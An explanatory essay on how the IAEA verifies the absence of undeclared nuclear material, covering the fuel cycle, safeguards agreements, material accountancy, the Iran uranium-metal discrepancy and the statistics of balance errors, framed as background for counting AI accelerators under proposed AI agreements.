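# Why the absence of undeclared fissile material can be verified, and which of the reasons carry over to AI accelerators

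## What the IAEA certifies when it finds no undeclared nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not use it for weapons. These checks are called safeguards. Inspectors count and weigh nuclear material, seal containers, run cameras in storage halls, take samples, and compare the results with what the state has reported. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 inspectors made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field across 191 states, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. The agency also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

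Each year the IAEA uses this work to issue a short finding about each state. For many states the finding covers only the material that the state declared. For 75 states in 2025 it also covered material that the state might have kept secret, even though inspectors see only a small part of any country. The IAEA can make this broader finding largely because of the physics of uranium and plutonium and the industry needed to make bomb material from them.

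An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Several proposed agreements on AI would have inspectors count accelerators much as they now count uranium, because training the largest models takes many thousands of these chips and a limit on training is hard to check without knowing who holds them.

### The nuclear fuel cycle

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Miners dig out the ore, and a mill processes it into yellowcake, a uranium oxide concentrate. A conversion plant then turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at about 57 °C.

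Enrichment plants use uranium in gas form because they separate its isotopes by weight. The gas usually passes through long rows of fast-spinning centrifuges. The slightly heavier molecules, which carry uranium-238, drift towards the wall, and each centrifuge passes on a stream a little richer in uranium-235. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to the 3 to 5% uranium-235 that most power reactors use and to the roughly 90% that weapon designers generally want. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU).

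A fuel plant makes low-enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal rods, which spend several years in a reactor. During that time, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239, which can also sustain a chain reaction. Every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium. Spent fuel from a typical power reactor is roughly 1% plutonium, mixed with leftover uranium and with fission products so radioactive that nobody can handle the rods without heavy shielding. To extract the plutonium, a process called reprocessing, operators chop up the rods behind thick walls, dissolve the fuel in acid and separate the plutonium with solvents. Some reactors run on natural uranium, so a state can make plutonium without enriching uranium.

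Bomb material leaves the fuel cycle at two places, as highly enriched uranium from the enrichment plant and as separated plutonium from the reprocessing plant. Yellowcake, natural uranium hexafluoride, reactor fuel and spent fuel cannot produce a nuclear explosion as they are, but each can be processed into material that can.

### What states declare and what inspectors may see

The duty to accept safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Five of its parties (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All the others have promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III obliges them to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, whether on their own territory or under their control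 elsewhere (IAEA, 2022).

A state meets this duty by concluding a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It submits an initial report on its nuclear material, which inspectors verify. The state then reports changes, and the inspectors keep checking. The full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. For material at earlier stages, such as most yellowcake, the agreement requires certain reports on imports and exports, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024).

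The agreement gives the IAEA the authority to check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out. An auditor can check much of a declaration's correctness with the ledger and a tour of the warehouse, but checking completeness means looking for other warehouses. In its training slides, the IAEA links correctness to the non-diversion of declared material, on which it offers "meaningful" assurance. It links completeness to the absence of undeclared material and activities, on which it offers "credible" assurance. It is hard to tell how much weight the two adjectives carry, but the slides keep the two tasks separate.

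The IAEA long had the authority to check that states' declarations were complete, but few tools for doing so. Its inspectors went mostly to places that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites, and in 1997 the Board of Governors, the 35-state body that oversees the agency, approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that brings an additional protocol into force also reports on its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors gain "complementary access", which lets them visit places they do not routinely inspect, usually at 24 hours' notice.

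By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had additional protocols, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Of the states with both, 138 had comprehensive agreements. The other six were the five nuclear-weapon states, which volunteer selected facilities for inspection, and India, whose agreement covers only specified items.

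Many states with little or no nuclear material also have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures. The original 1974 text suspended even the requirement to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify. The Board revised the text in 2005, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that still use the old version, of which there were 15 in 2024.

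### Two findings that people run together

The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* ties each possible finding to the agreements in force. For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency checks whether anyone diverted declared material from peaceful use and whether anyone made or processed undeclared material at a declared site, for instance by running an extra batch through a declared enrichment plant. If it finds no indication of either, it concludes that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities".

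Where the state also has an Additional Protocol and the IAEA has finished evaluating the country as a whole, the agency can add that it found "no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities" and conclude that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". This is the broader conclusion. It has "all" where the narrower one has "declared", so it also covers every building in the country that the state never mentioned.

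Press reports tend to blur the difference. The United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for 2025, its fourth in a row. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reported that this "confirms that all declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use", with no indication of anything undeclared. The article uses "confirms" for the narrower finding and omits that the IAEA's conclusion also covers undeclared material. The IAEA does use "confirm" for the aim of its checks, but its formal findings use "concluded".

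### Why "no indication" is weaker than proof

The IAEA reports that it found no indication of undeclared nuclear material in a country and concludes "on this basis" that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It infers this conclusion about the country from the results of a search, so the conclusion's strength depends on how good the search was.

A little probability makes the dependence plain. Let $p$ be the chance, before a year's work, that a state is hiding material, and let $d$ be the chance that the work would turn up an indication if it were. Suppose, for simplicity, that an honest state never produces a false alarm. After a year with no indication, the chance that the state is hiding something is

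$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

If $p$ is 5% (an invented figure) and the search would catch a cheat four times in five, a clean year lowers the chance that the state is cheating to about 1%. If the search would catch a cheat only one time in five, the chance falls to about 4%. If it could never catch a cheat, the chance stays at 5% after any number of clean years. The chance reaches zero only if $d$ is exactly 1, and no inspectorate is certain to catch every cheat.

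The IAEA's rules reflect this reasoning, though not as a formula. The agency also looks for signs of hidden activity in states that have no Additional Protocol, and would report any it found. When it finds none there, it still draws only the narrower conclusion, because without the protocol's measures it cannot give credible assurance about the state as a whole. Finding no indication is weaker evidence in these states because the search had less chance of finding something. Syria has been one of them. The IAEA assesses that a building at Dair Alzour, destroyed in 2007, was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

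Ukraine is a different case. It has both agreements, and the IAEA reported no indication of proliferation concern there for 2025. The agency still withheld the broader conclusion because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some material that Ukraine had declared earlier, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026). Withholding the conclusion is not an accusation, and a state can go without it for years for reasons outside its control.

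For each state, the IAEA compares what the state has reported, what inspectors and laboratories have found, and information from elsewhere, including open sources and third parties. It checks whether these are consistent, whether the state gave access where it had to, and whether every anomaly has been dealt with. The final test is whether the agency has found any indication that "in its judgement, would give rise to a safeguards concern". The agency therefore uses judgement in deciding both what counts as an indication and when the evaluation is complete.

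The conclusion holds for one calendar year, and the IAEA can decline to renew it. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) states that the agency was unable to draw the broader conclusion for one state that had previously received it.

A state that keeps the broader conclusion benefits from "integrated safeguards" once the necessary arrangements are in place. The IAEA then adjusts how often and how intensively it checks declared sites, because it is more confident that nothing is hidden elsewhere. This saves effort, but if the broader conclusion is mistaken, the agency could miss undeclared material and might also check declared material less closely.

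### How many states receive the broader conclusion

For 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements, according to the European Union's statement to the Board of Governors in June 2026. The agency's full yearly report goes first to the Board, whose members then decide on releasing part of it. At the same meeting, Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asked that the report's Safeguards Statement for 2025 be made public (*Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026).

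| Year | States with both agreements | Broader conclusion | Evaluation still under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 75 | 32 | 43 |
| 2023 | 136 | 74 | 62 |
| 2024 | 137 | 75 | 61 |
| 2025 | 138 | 75 | 63 |

The row for 2006 comes from the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2006*. For 2024, the IAEA reported that Morocco had received the broader conclusion for the first time. The 2024 figures add up to one state fewer than the total because one state with both agreements still had the old small quantities protocol and received no conclusion, according to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA). Between 2024 and 2025, the number of states with the broader conclusion stayed the same, while the number under evaluation rose by two. One of the two is Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2025. The other may well be the state that had no conclusion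 the year before. In its statement on the 2025 report, the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026) counted 140 states with both agreements by June 2026, after Guinea and Somalia had joined.

The proportion is about 54%, up from 43% in 2006, but it shows little about how hard the finding was to reach. The list for 2023 includes the Holy See, Monaco and Andorra as well as Canada, Germany, Japan and the Republic of Korea. The IAEA has little to evaluate in a microstate with no nuclear industry. Japan has power reactors, an enrichment plant and a large reprocessing plant that is not yet in commercial operation, and it has received the conclusion every year since 2004.

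None of the nine states known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons is on the list. The five nuclear-weapon states offer only selected facilities for safeguards. India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards on particular items, and the IAEA carries out none in North Korea. Iran is a non-nuclear-weapon state under a comprehensive agreement, but the IAEA (2026) reported that for 2025 it could draw no conclusion about the material at several Iranian facilities, including 440 kg of HEU that inspectors have not verified since June 2025. The IAEA has therefore drawn the broader conclusion only for countries that have given up nuclear weapons and accepted close inspection.

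### How much material, and how soon

A finding of no undeclared material means little without some idea of how much would matter. The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which means about 28 kg of metal at 90% enrichment or 125 kg at 20%. For natural uranium, which a state would first have to enrich or irradiate, it is 10 tonnes.

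These are planning figures and include an allowance for losses in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer can use less. A tonne of spent power-reactor fuel that is 1% plutonium contains slightly more than one significant quantity, mixed with the fission products.

Time matters as well as amount. If inspectors discovered a diversion a year after it happened, the material might already be in a weapon. The IAEA therefore sets timeliness goals, target periods within which it should detect that a significant quantity has gone missing:

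- one month for separated plutonium, HEU and other material that could go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation
- three months for the same substances inside irradiated fuel
- one year for natural and low-enriched uranium

The periods roughly follow from how long a state would need to turn each material into metal components for a bomb. Plutonium metal might take about a week, and spent fuel some months, because the state would have to reprocess it first.

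For hidden activity, IAEA analysts list the plausible paths by which a particular state could acquire a significant quantity, whether from declared material or through undeclared plants, and estimate how long each would take. The IAEA and experts from member states have defined a model undeclared facility with standard processing times, and listed the equipment, industry and know-how it would need. Paths of two years or less count as near term, those of two to five years as medium term, and longer ones as long term. Inspectors focus more on short paths and on those that involve enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium or HEU. The method assumes there are few enough paths to list.

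### The argument for finding nothing hidden

Four facts about fissile material do most of the work in moving from a clean search to a conclusion about a whole country.

1. Fissile material is conserved. Storage and chemical processing neither create nor destroy its atoms, and where a reactor does change them, operators can calculate by how much.
2. It is long-lived. Uranium and plutonium made decades ago are still there, and still usable.
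3. It is scarce in weapon-usable form. Nobody can mine HEU, and no open market sells it or separated plutonium.
4. It comes from few routes, and each of them needs large or specialised plants.

Fissile material is conserved and long-lived, which supports the part of the finding about declared material. Inspectors can compare what a state should have with what they measure, a calculation called a material balance, and a shortfall larger than measurement error can explain means that material is missing. Fissile material is also scarce and there are few ways to make it, which supports the part about undeclared material. A state that wants a secret stock and cannot take it from the declared one needs a secret industry to make it, with feedstock, machinery, staff and waste that somebody could notice. If the declared stock balances and nobody notices such an industry, the most likely explanation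 is that no secret stock exists.

The reasoning is weakest at the word "could". A small, well-hidden enrichment plant might go unnoticed, and the value of $d$ in the formula above depends on how likely that is. The argument also applies poorly to material bought or stolen abroad, where the industry belongs to someone else, and to material that a state made before its first declaration, in plants that have since closed.

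Each of the four facts supports verification in a different way. If the quantity of fissile material were not conserved, a shortfall in the books would be no evidence of diversion. If the material wore out within a few years, an old hidden stock would matter much less, and operators could explain away missing items as scrap. If it were common, a state could buy a hidden stock without building anything. If hundreds of ordinary factories could make it, inspectors would have no short list of things to look for. A count of AI accelerators would have to address each of these points separately.

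## Why fissile material does not disappear: conservation and long half-lives

Inspectors can treat a missing kilogram of plutonium as evidence because plutonium atoms do not vanish in a vault, a furnace or a tank of acid. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, complemented by seals and cameras. It compares the work to financial accounting but warns that the two differ greatly. One difference helps inspectors. A kilogram of uranium still exists somewhere after an operator writes it off, whereas a bank that writes off a bad debt has lost the money for good.

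### What stays the same

Conservation is a statement about the atoms of a particular isotope inside a particular boundary, such as the walls of a plant. Over any period,

$$N_{\text{end}} = N_{\text{start}} + \text{entered} - \text{left} + \text{created} - \text{destroyed}.$$

Only nuclear reactions and radioactive decay can create or destroy atoms of an isotope. Chemistry rearranges the electrons around a nucleus but does not change the nucleus. When workers melt, dissolve or burn uranium, or mix it with something else, the last two terms stay at zero apart from a little decay.

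The weight of the material changes with its chemical form. A hundred kilograms of uranium weighs about 148 kg as uranium hexafluoride, because of the fluorine, and about 113 kg as the uranium dioxide in reactor fuel. Accountants therefore record only the weight of the nuclear material in a compound. Under the rules in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, states report plutonium in grams of contained plutonium, and enriched uranium in both total grams of uranium and grams of fissile uranium isotopes.

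They need both numbers because enrichment moves uranium-235 from one container to another without making any. Let $F$, $P$ and $W$ be the weights of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste stream, which engineers call tails, and let $x$ be the share of uranium-235 in each. Then

$$F = P + W \qquad \text{and} \qquad F x_F = P x_P + W x_W.$$

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 7.11 kg of uranium-235, and enriches it to 4.5% uranium-235, leaving 0.25% in the tails. The equations give 108 kg of product and 892 kg of tails. The product holds 4.88 kg of uranium-235 and the tails hold 2.23 kg, which together make the 7.11 kg that went in.

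Suppose a plant has a declared stock of HEU, and the operator steals 28 kg of it at 90% enrichment and adds 28 kg of natural uranium to the tails to cover the theft. The total weight of uranium still balances, but the uranium-235 is 25 kg short, which is a full significant quantity. The operator cannot make up that shortfall with natural uranium without upsetting the total uranium balance.

Conservation does not help inspectors detect material that was never declared. An operator could bring in about 5.5 tonnes of undeclared natural uranium, make 28 kg of HEU from it, and remove both the product and the tails. The declared material would still balance because none of it was used. Inspectors have to detect this by other means.

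### Reactors consume uranium and create plutonium

Fission permanently destroys fissile material. A uranium-235 nucleus, for example, splits into two lighter nuclei, of elements such as caesium and strontium. In the same fuel, uranium-238 that absorbs neutrons turns into plutonium-239 over a few days.

Accountants record these changes as nuclear loss or nuclear production. Nuclear loss is any transformation of nuclear material into another element or isotope, including decay in storage. Nuclear production is the creation of fissile material by irradiation. The same fuel rod needs both entries, because some of the new plutonium splits before the rod leaves the reactor.

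The heat that reactor fuel releases shows how much of it has split. Splitting about one gram of uranium or plutonium releases roughly one megawatt-day, the heat that a one-megawatt source gives off in a day. A tonne of modern power-reactor fuel might release 50,000 megawatt-days before operators remove it, which means that slightly more than 50 kg of its atoms have split. The fuel contains about 45 kg of uranium-235 when it goes in. When it comes out, it contains less than 10 kg of uranium-235 and some 10 to 12 kg of plutonium.

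Operators calculate the amount of plutonium inside the rods from records of the reactor's heat output and of where each fuel assembly sat in the core. If an operator ran the reactor harder than recorded, or irradiated extra uranium, the calculation would miss the additional plutonium. No one measures the plutonium directly until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and its staff sample the solution, which may happen decades later or never.

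Accounting for fissile material therefore relies on conservation in both reactors and storage vaults, but reactors also require a model of what happened in the core, and vaults require a correction for decay.

### How much decays

Radioactive decay follows a simple law. If an isotope has half-life $T$, the share that remains after time $t$ is $2^{-t/T}$. For the isotopes that matter in safeguards, this gives:

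| Isotope | Half-life (years) | Share gone after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | 704 million | 0.000005% |
| Uranium-238 | 4.5 billion | 0.0000008% |
| Plutonium-238 | 88 | 33% |
| Plutonium-239 | 24,100 | 0.14% |
| Plutonium-240 | 6,560 | 0.5% |
| Plutonium-241 | 14.3 | 91% |
| Plutonium-242 | 375,000 | 0.01% |

In half a century, a significant quantity of uranium-235 (25 kg) loses about a milligram to radioactive decay, and 8 kg of pure plutonium-239 loses less than 12 grams.

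Plutonium-241 complicates the accounting because it decays into americium-241, a different element, which the plutonium account does not include. It forms when plutonium stays in a reactor long enough to absorb more neutrons. The plutonium that weapon states make with short irradiations (weapon-grade plutonium) therefore contains little of it, while plutonium from power reactors (reactor-grade plutonium) contains a good deal.

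A plausible composition for freshly separated reactor-grade plutonium is 2% plutonium-238, 53% plutonium-239, 25% plutonium-240, 14% plutonium-241 and 6% plutonium-242. A tonne of it loses nearly 7 kg to radioactive decay in the first year, 56 kg in ten years and about 136 kg, or 17 significant quantities, in fifty. Accounts that omitted this decay would show a shortage of almost one significant quantity at the first annual stocktake. Weapon-grade plutonium, with perhaps half a percent of plutonium-241, loses only about 0.6% in fifty years.

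The correction is easy if the accountant knows the isotopic composition and the date of measurement, since nothing that an operator does to plutonium in a vault changes the rate of decay. The same decay also works as a clock. Chemical purification strips the americium out, and afterwards it builds up again at a known rate. If $R$ is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, the time since the last purification is approximately

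$$t = T \log_2 (1 + R),$$

with $T$ the 14.3-year half-life. A ratio of 0.62 means about ten years. A laboratory can thus compare a sample's age with the date on which a state says that it separated the plutonium.

Plutonium becomes harder to handle as it ages, because americium builds up in it and gives off heat and penetrating radiation. But chemists can remove the americium, and nearly all the plutonium-239 is still there. Because old stocks stay usable, fissile-material inspectors have to reconstruct everything a state has ever produced. An AI accelerator's useful life, by contrast, is a matter of years.

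### Material that is only off the books

Operators lose track of a good deal of nuclear material that still exists. Powder settles in ducts, solution dries on the walls of tanks, and uranium coats the inside of pipes. The IAEA calls this hold-up, meaning material that remains in and around the equipment after a plant shuts down. Staff recover some of it when they change filters or clean the machinery, and some only when they dismantle the plant, perhaps forty years after the material went in. Until then they estimate it from models of the equipment, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements, and declare the estimate as part of the inventory.

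Scrap is rejected process material that operators can recycle, either directly or after cleaning. Waste contains nuclear material that is too dilute or too hard to separate for recovery to be practicable. The IAEA can end safeguards on waste once it determines that the material meets certain technical conditions. If the material does not meet them, but the state considers recovery impracticable for now, the waste leaves the plant's inventory but stays in storage under safeguards.

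The accounting system records these cases under separate entries, so a reader who knows the entries can tell which write-offs are for atoms that no longer exist.

| Entry | What the operator reports | What has become of the material |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear loss | Fission, conversion to another isotope, or decay | It no longer exists in its former form |
| Measured discard | Disposal that makes a measured or estimated amount unfit for nuclear use | It exists, in disposed waste |
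| Transfer to retained waste | Material that seems unrecoverable for now | It exists, in storage on the site |
| Other loss | An irretrievable accident, or theft | It exists, perhaps in someone else's hands |
| Accidental gain | Unforeseen material that turns up outside a stocktake | It existed all along |

Nuclear loss is the only exception to conservation. The other write-offs are claims about where the atoms went, and an operator could misuse any of them to hide a diversion, for example by overstating how much uranium left in the waste. An operator might choose waste because inspectors find it harder to measure than clean product.

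Dilution also moves uranium out of the weapon-usable category in the accounts without destroying it. Mixing 1 kg of 90% HEU with about 23 kg of natural uranium gives 24 kg of reactor fuel at 4.4%. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of HEU from its weapons programme in a similar way between 1993 and 2013, and American power stations burned the resulting fuel. All the uranium-235 survives the mixing, but no one can make a bomb from the mixture without enriching it again.

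The IAEA's effective kilogram reflects this. For enriched uranium, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the kilogram of HEU counts as 0.81 effective kilograms before dilution and the 24 kg of fuel as about 0.05 afterwards. Mixing plutonium with uranium gives much weaker protection, because they are different elements and a reprocessing plant can separate them with chemistry alone.

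### The missing uranium at Jaber Ibn Hayan

Iran's case has been a long test of whether a discrepancy in nuclear material accounts persists. Between 1995 and 2000, scientists at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran carried out undeclared experiments in which they converted uranium between chemical forms and made uranium metal. In 2003 and 2004, Iran told the IAEA how much uranium the solid waste from this work contained. It later sent the waste, along with some metal items, to its Uranium Conversion Facility at Isfahan, where workers dissolved it.

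Dissolving the solid waste helped the inspectors, because a well-stirred solution is the same throughout, whereas a sample from one corner of a drum of it may not represent the rest. In March 2022 the inspectors verified the dissolution, for which Iran had declared 302.7 kg of natural uranium, and measured an amount that did not match the declaration.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) recounts how the dispute then moved from the uranium accounts at Isfahan to those for the metal experiments. In February 2024 Iran submitted corrected reports, and the IAEA considered the discrepancy at Isfahan settled. But the corrected figures put less uranium in the waste than Iran had declared two decades earlier, and if less had ended up as waste, more must have gone somewhere else. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that the balance for the metal experiments did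 not close and that measurement error could not explain the gap. By September it had raised its estimate of the missing amount.

The experiments involved chemistry and metalworking, which destroy no uranium, and natural uranium loses only a few billionths of its atoms to decay in 25 years. Neither could explain the discrepancy. The IAEA had also excluded measurement error as a sufficient explanation, so either the account of the experiments was wrong or uranium had left the laboratory without a record.

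The IAEA gave its fullest assessment to the Board of Governors on 31 May 2025. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, report that the agency linked the gap to about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal from the experiments. The agency assessed that some of this metal went to Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran where Iranian specialists drilled and processed natural uranium in 2003 for explosively driven neutron sources. Such a source releases a burst of neutrons when explosives compress it, which can start a bomb's chain reaction.

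Ten kilograms of natural uranium is a thousandth of a significant quantity, so the metal mattered as evidence of a weapons project rather than as material for a bomb. The balance could show that Iran's account of the experiments was wrong, but not what had happened to the metal. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA could not determine whether the uranium was still unaccounted for, had been consumed in other work, or had been mixed with declared material.

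Each possibility is compatible with conservation. If technicians blew the metal up in tests, its atoms still exist as dust that nobody can gather and weigh. If someone added it to Iran's declared natural uranium, that stock of hundreds of tonnes contains an extra 10 kg, which may look much like the rest. If it is in a container, only finding the container would settle the matter. Inspectors could learn little from Lavisan-Shian itself, because Iran had levelled the site in 2003 and 2004.

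Iran rejects the finding. In a written reply of 3 June 2025, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its mission to the IAEA says that the material at the laboratory (JHL) had been under IAEA seal since 2003, that inspectors had verified it repeatedly, and that "there was no material imbalance at JHL". It also says that the agency had never raised the neutron sources with Iran before, that the evidence came from Israel and was fabricated, and that the Board had closed the questions about Iran's past work in 2015. Iran says that it has never had undeclared nuclear material.

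A seal shows that nobody opened a container after the inspectors closed it, but the dispute concerns what happened before 2003. If a drum held less uranium than its label stated when the inspectors sealed it, the error would have remained. Iran's reply raises a fair question about why repeated checks had not revealed the shortfall earlier. Much of the answer is probably that solid waste is hard to measure. Iran's own corrected reports of February 2024, which lowered the figure for the waste, also weaken its position. In October 2024, after the IAEA had pressed Iran on what the lower figure implied, Iran said that the reports would have to be revised, but the agency declined to reopen them.

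The link to Lavisan-Shian rests on information from outside the accounts, and someone who doubted that information could still accept that the uranium did not balance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* treats the inquiry as ordinary accountancy, in which Iran must supply enough information to establish whether all its material is accounted for but need not confess to a weapons programme. The association also stresses that the IAEA found no credible indications of a current, undeclared weapons programme.

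A gap of this kind does not close by itself. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reported that Iran had still not engaged with the agency on the issues from the previous year's assessment. France, Germany, Britain and the United States repeated the complaint in September, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

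By then the physical evidence was also harder to reach. In June 2025, Israel and the United States had damaged the Isfahan plant where workers dissolved the waste. In November 2026, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in the June 2025 strikes.

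## Closing a material balance, and how much its error can hide

The dispute over Jaber Ibn Hayan arose from a material balance that did not close. Plants that process uranium or plutonium as powder, gas or liquid usually draw up a balance once a year, and it rarely closes exactly. A gap may come from theft, a leak, or small errors in scales and laboratory instruments. Inspectors therefore compare each gap with the error they would expect from the measurements alone.

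### Opening stock, flows and closing stock

The IAEA first divides a plant into material balance areas, using design information from the state. An area can be a whole reactor, one section of a factory or a storage hall. Staff must be able to measure everything that crosses its boundary and, when a balance is due, the whole stock inside it.

Staff first measure the opening stock. Over the following months they record increases, such as deliveries, and decreases, such as shipments, measured waste and decay. At the end of the period they measure the stock again. The material unaccounted for, or MUF, is

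$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{increases} - \text{decreases}) - \text{closing stock}.$$

The sum in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel and sends out 7,900 kg as product and measured waste. Its book inventory is 600 kg. If staff find 560 kg, MUF is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. If they find 640 kg, MUF is minus 40 kg, and some of the measurements must be wrong, since the plant does not create plutonium.

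The next year's balance starts from the 560 kg that staff measured, so it no longer includes the missing 40 kg. Inspectors can keep track of it by adding up MUF over several years. A plant that is 40 kg short one year and 35 kg over the next probably has imprecise instruments, but one that is 40 kg short every year needs to explain the shortfall.

Each measurement in the formula has some error, so MUF varies even when nothing is missing. Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation of MUF due to these errors. In an honest plant, MUF should fall within one sigma-MUF of zero in about two years out of three. Safeguards statisticians usually set the alarm at two to three times sigma-MUF, according to Burr, Bonner and colleagues in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*.

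The operator makes these measurements, and may be working for the state that inspectors are checking. A dishonest operator could take plutonium and leave the records accurate, hoping that the shortfall looks like measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". The operator could instead falsify the records to make the balance close, for example by overstating the contents of a can. To catch this, inspectors remeasure a random sample of the items, often with portable instruments that detect radiation through a container's wall. These instruments are less accurate. Burr and colleagues put the operators' error at 2% or less, but report errors of 4% to 20% for one portable method on some uranium items.

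### Counting items and measuring bulk material

Accountants can count nuclear material that comes in separate, identifiable units, such as fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. Each assembly has a serial number. Most reactors and fuel stores work this way, so their material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. Any other value means that the records are wrong or an assembly is missing. AI accelerators would also be countable, since each is a separate chip.

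A count can still mislead, because a cheat could leave a dummy in place of a fuel assembly or borrow an assembly from another site for the day of the inspection. Inspectors therefore check items' identities and test whether they are what they seem. Spent fuel in a storage pool, for example, gives off a blue glow called Cerenkov radiation, which inspectors look for from above with a special viewer. Some reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and during that time inspectors rely on a seal on the closed core.

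Inspectors rarely need to test everything. If a cheat has tampered with $D$ items out of $N$, and $\beta$ is the chance that the inspectors are willing to run of missing all of them, the IAEA tests

$$n = N\left(1 - \beta^{1/D}\right)$$

items, rounded up. Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Someone who wants 8 kg could empty four cans, and inspectors would have to test 88 cans for a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four. For a 50% chance they would need to test 32. The thief could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. Twelve tests would then give a 90% chance of hitting a tampered can, but each test would have to be accurate enough to reveal that 200 g was missing from 2 kg. Inspectors therefore combine many quick, crude tests with a few precise ones.

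Plants that convert, enrich or reprocess uranium, or make it into fuel, handle loose powder, gas or solution, which staff have to weigh, sample and analyse. Here MUF is never zero except by coincidence. The IAEA lists the error that it expects when each kind of plant closes a balance, as a standard deviation:

| Material and place | Expected error |
|---|---|
| Uranium at an enrichment plant | 0.2% |
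| Uranium at a fuel factory | 0.3% |
| Plutonium at a fuel factory | 0.5% |
| Uranium at a reprocessing plant | 0.8% |
| Plutonium at a reprocessing plant | 1% |
| Scrap in a separate store | 4% |
| Waste in a separate store | 25% |

At a large factory, a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year at 4.5% enrichment handles 45 tonnes of uranium-235, so a sigma-MUF of 0.3% is 135 kg. For uranium below 20% enrichment, a significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, so this is nearly two significant quantities. A thief would still have to enrich the uranium further, which gives inspectors another chance to notice.

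### What a yearly balance can catch

A reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with an error of 1% has a sigma-MUF of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Suppose that the inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. On a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so they set the alarm at 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg. If someone has taken an amount $L$, MUF scatters around $L$ instead of around zero, and the chance of an alarm is

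$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{L}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is sigma-MUF and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. For a 95% chance of an alarm, $L$ has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, which makes 3.29 sigma-MUF in all. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, derive the same rule, rounded to 3.3. For the plant in the example it gives 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

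| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 64% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

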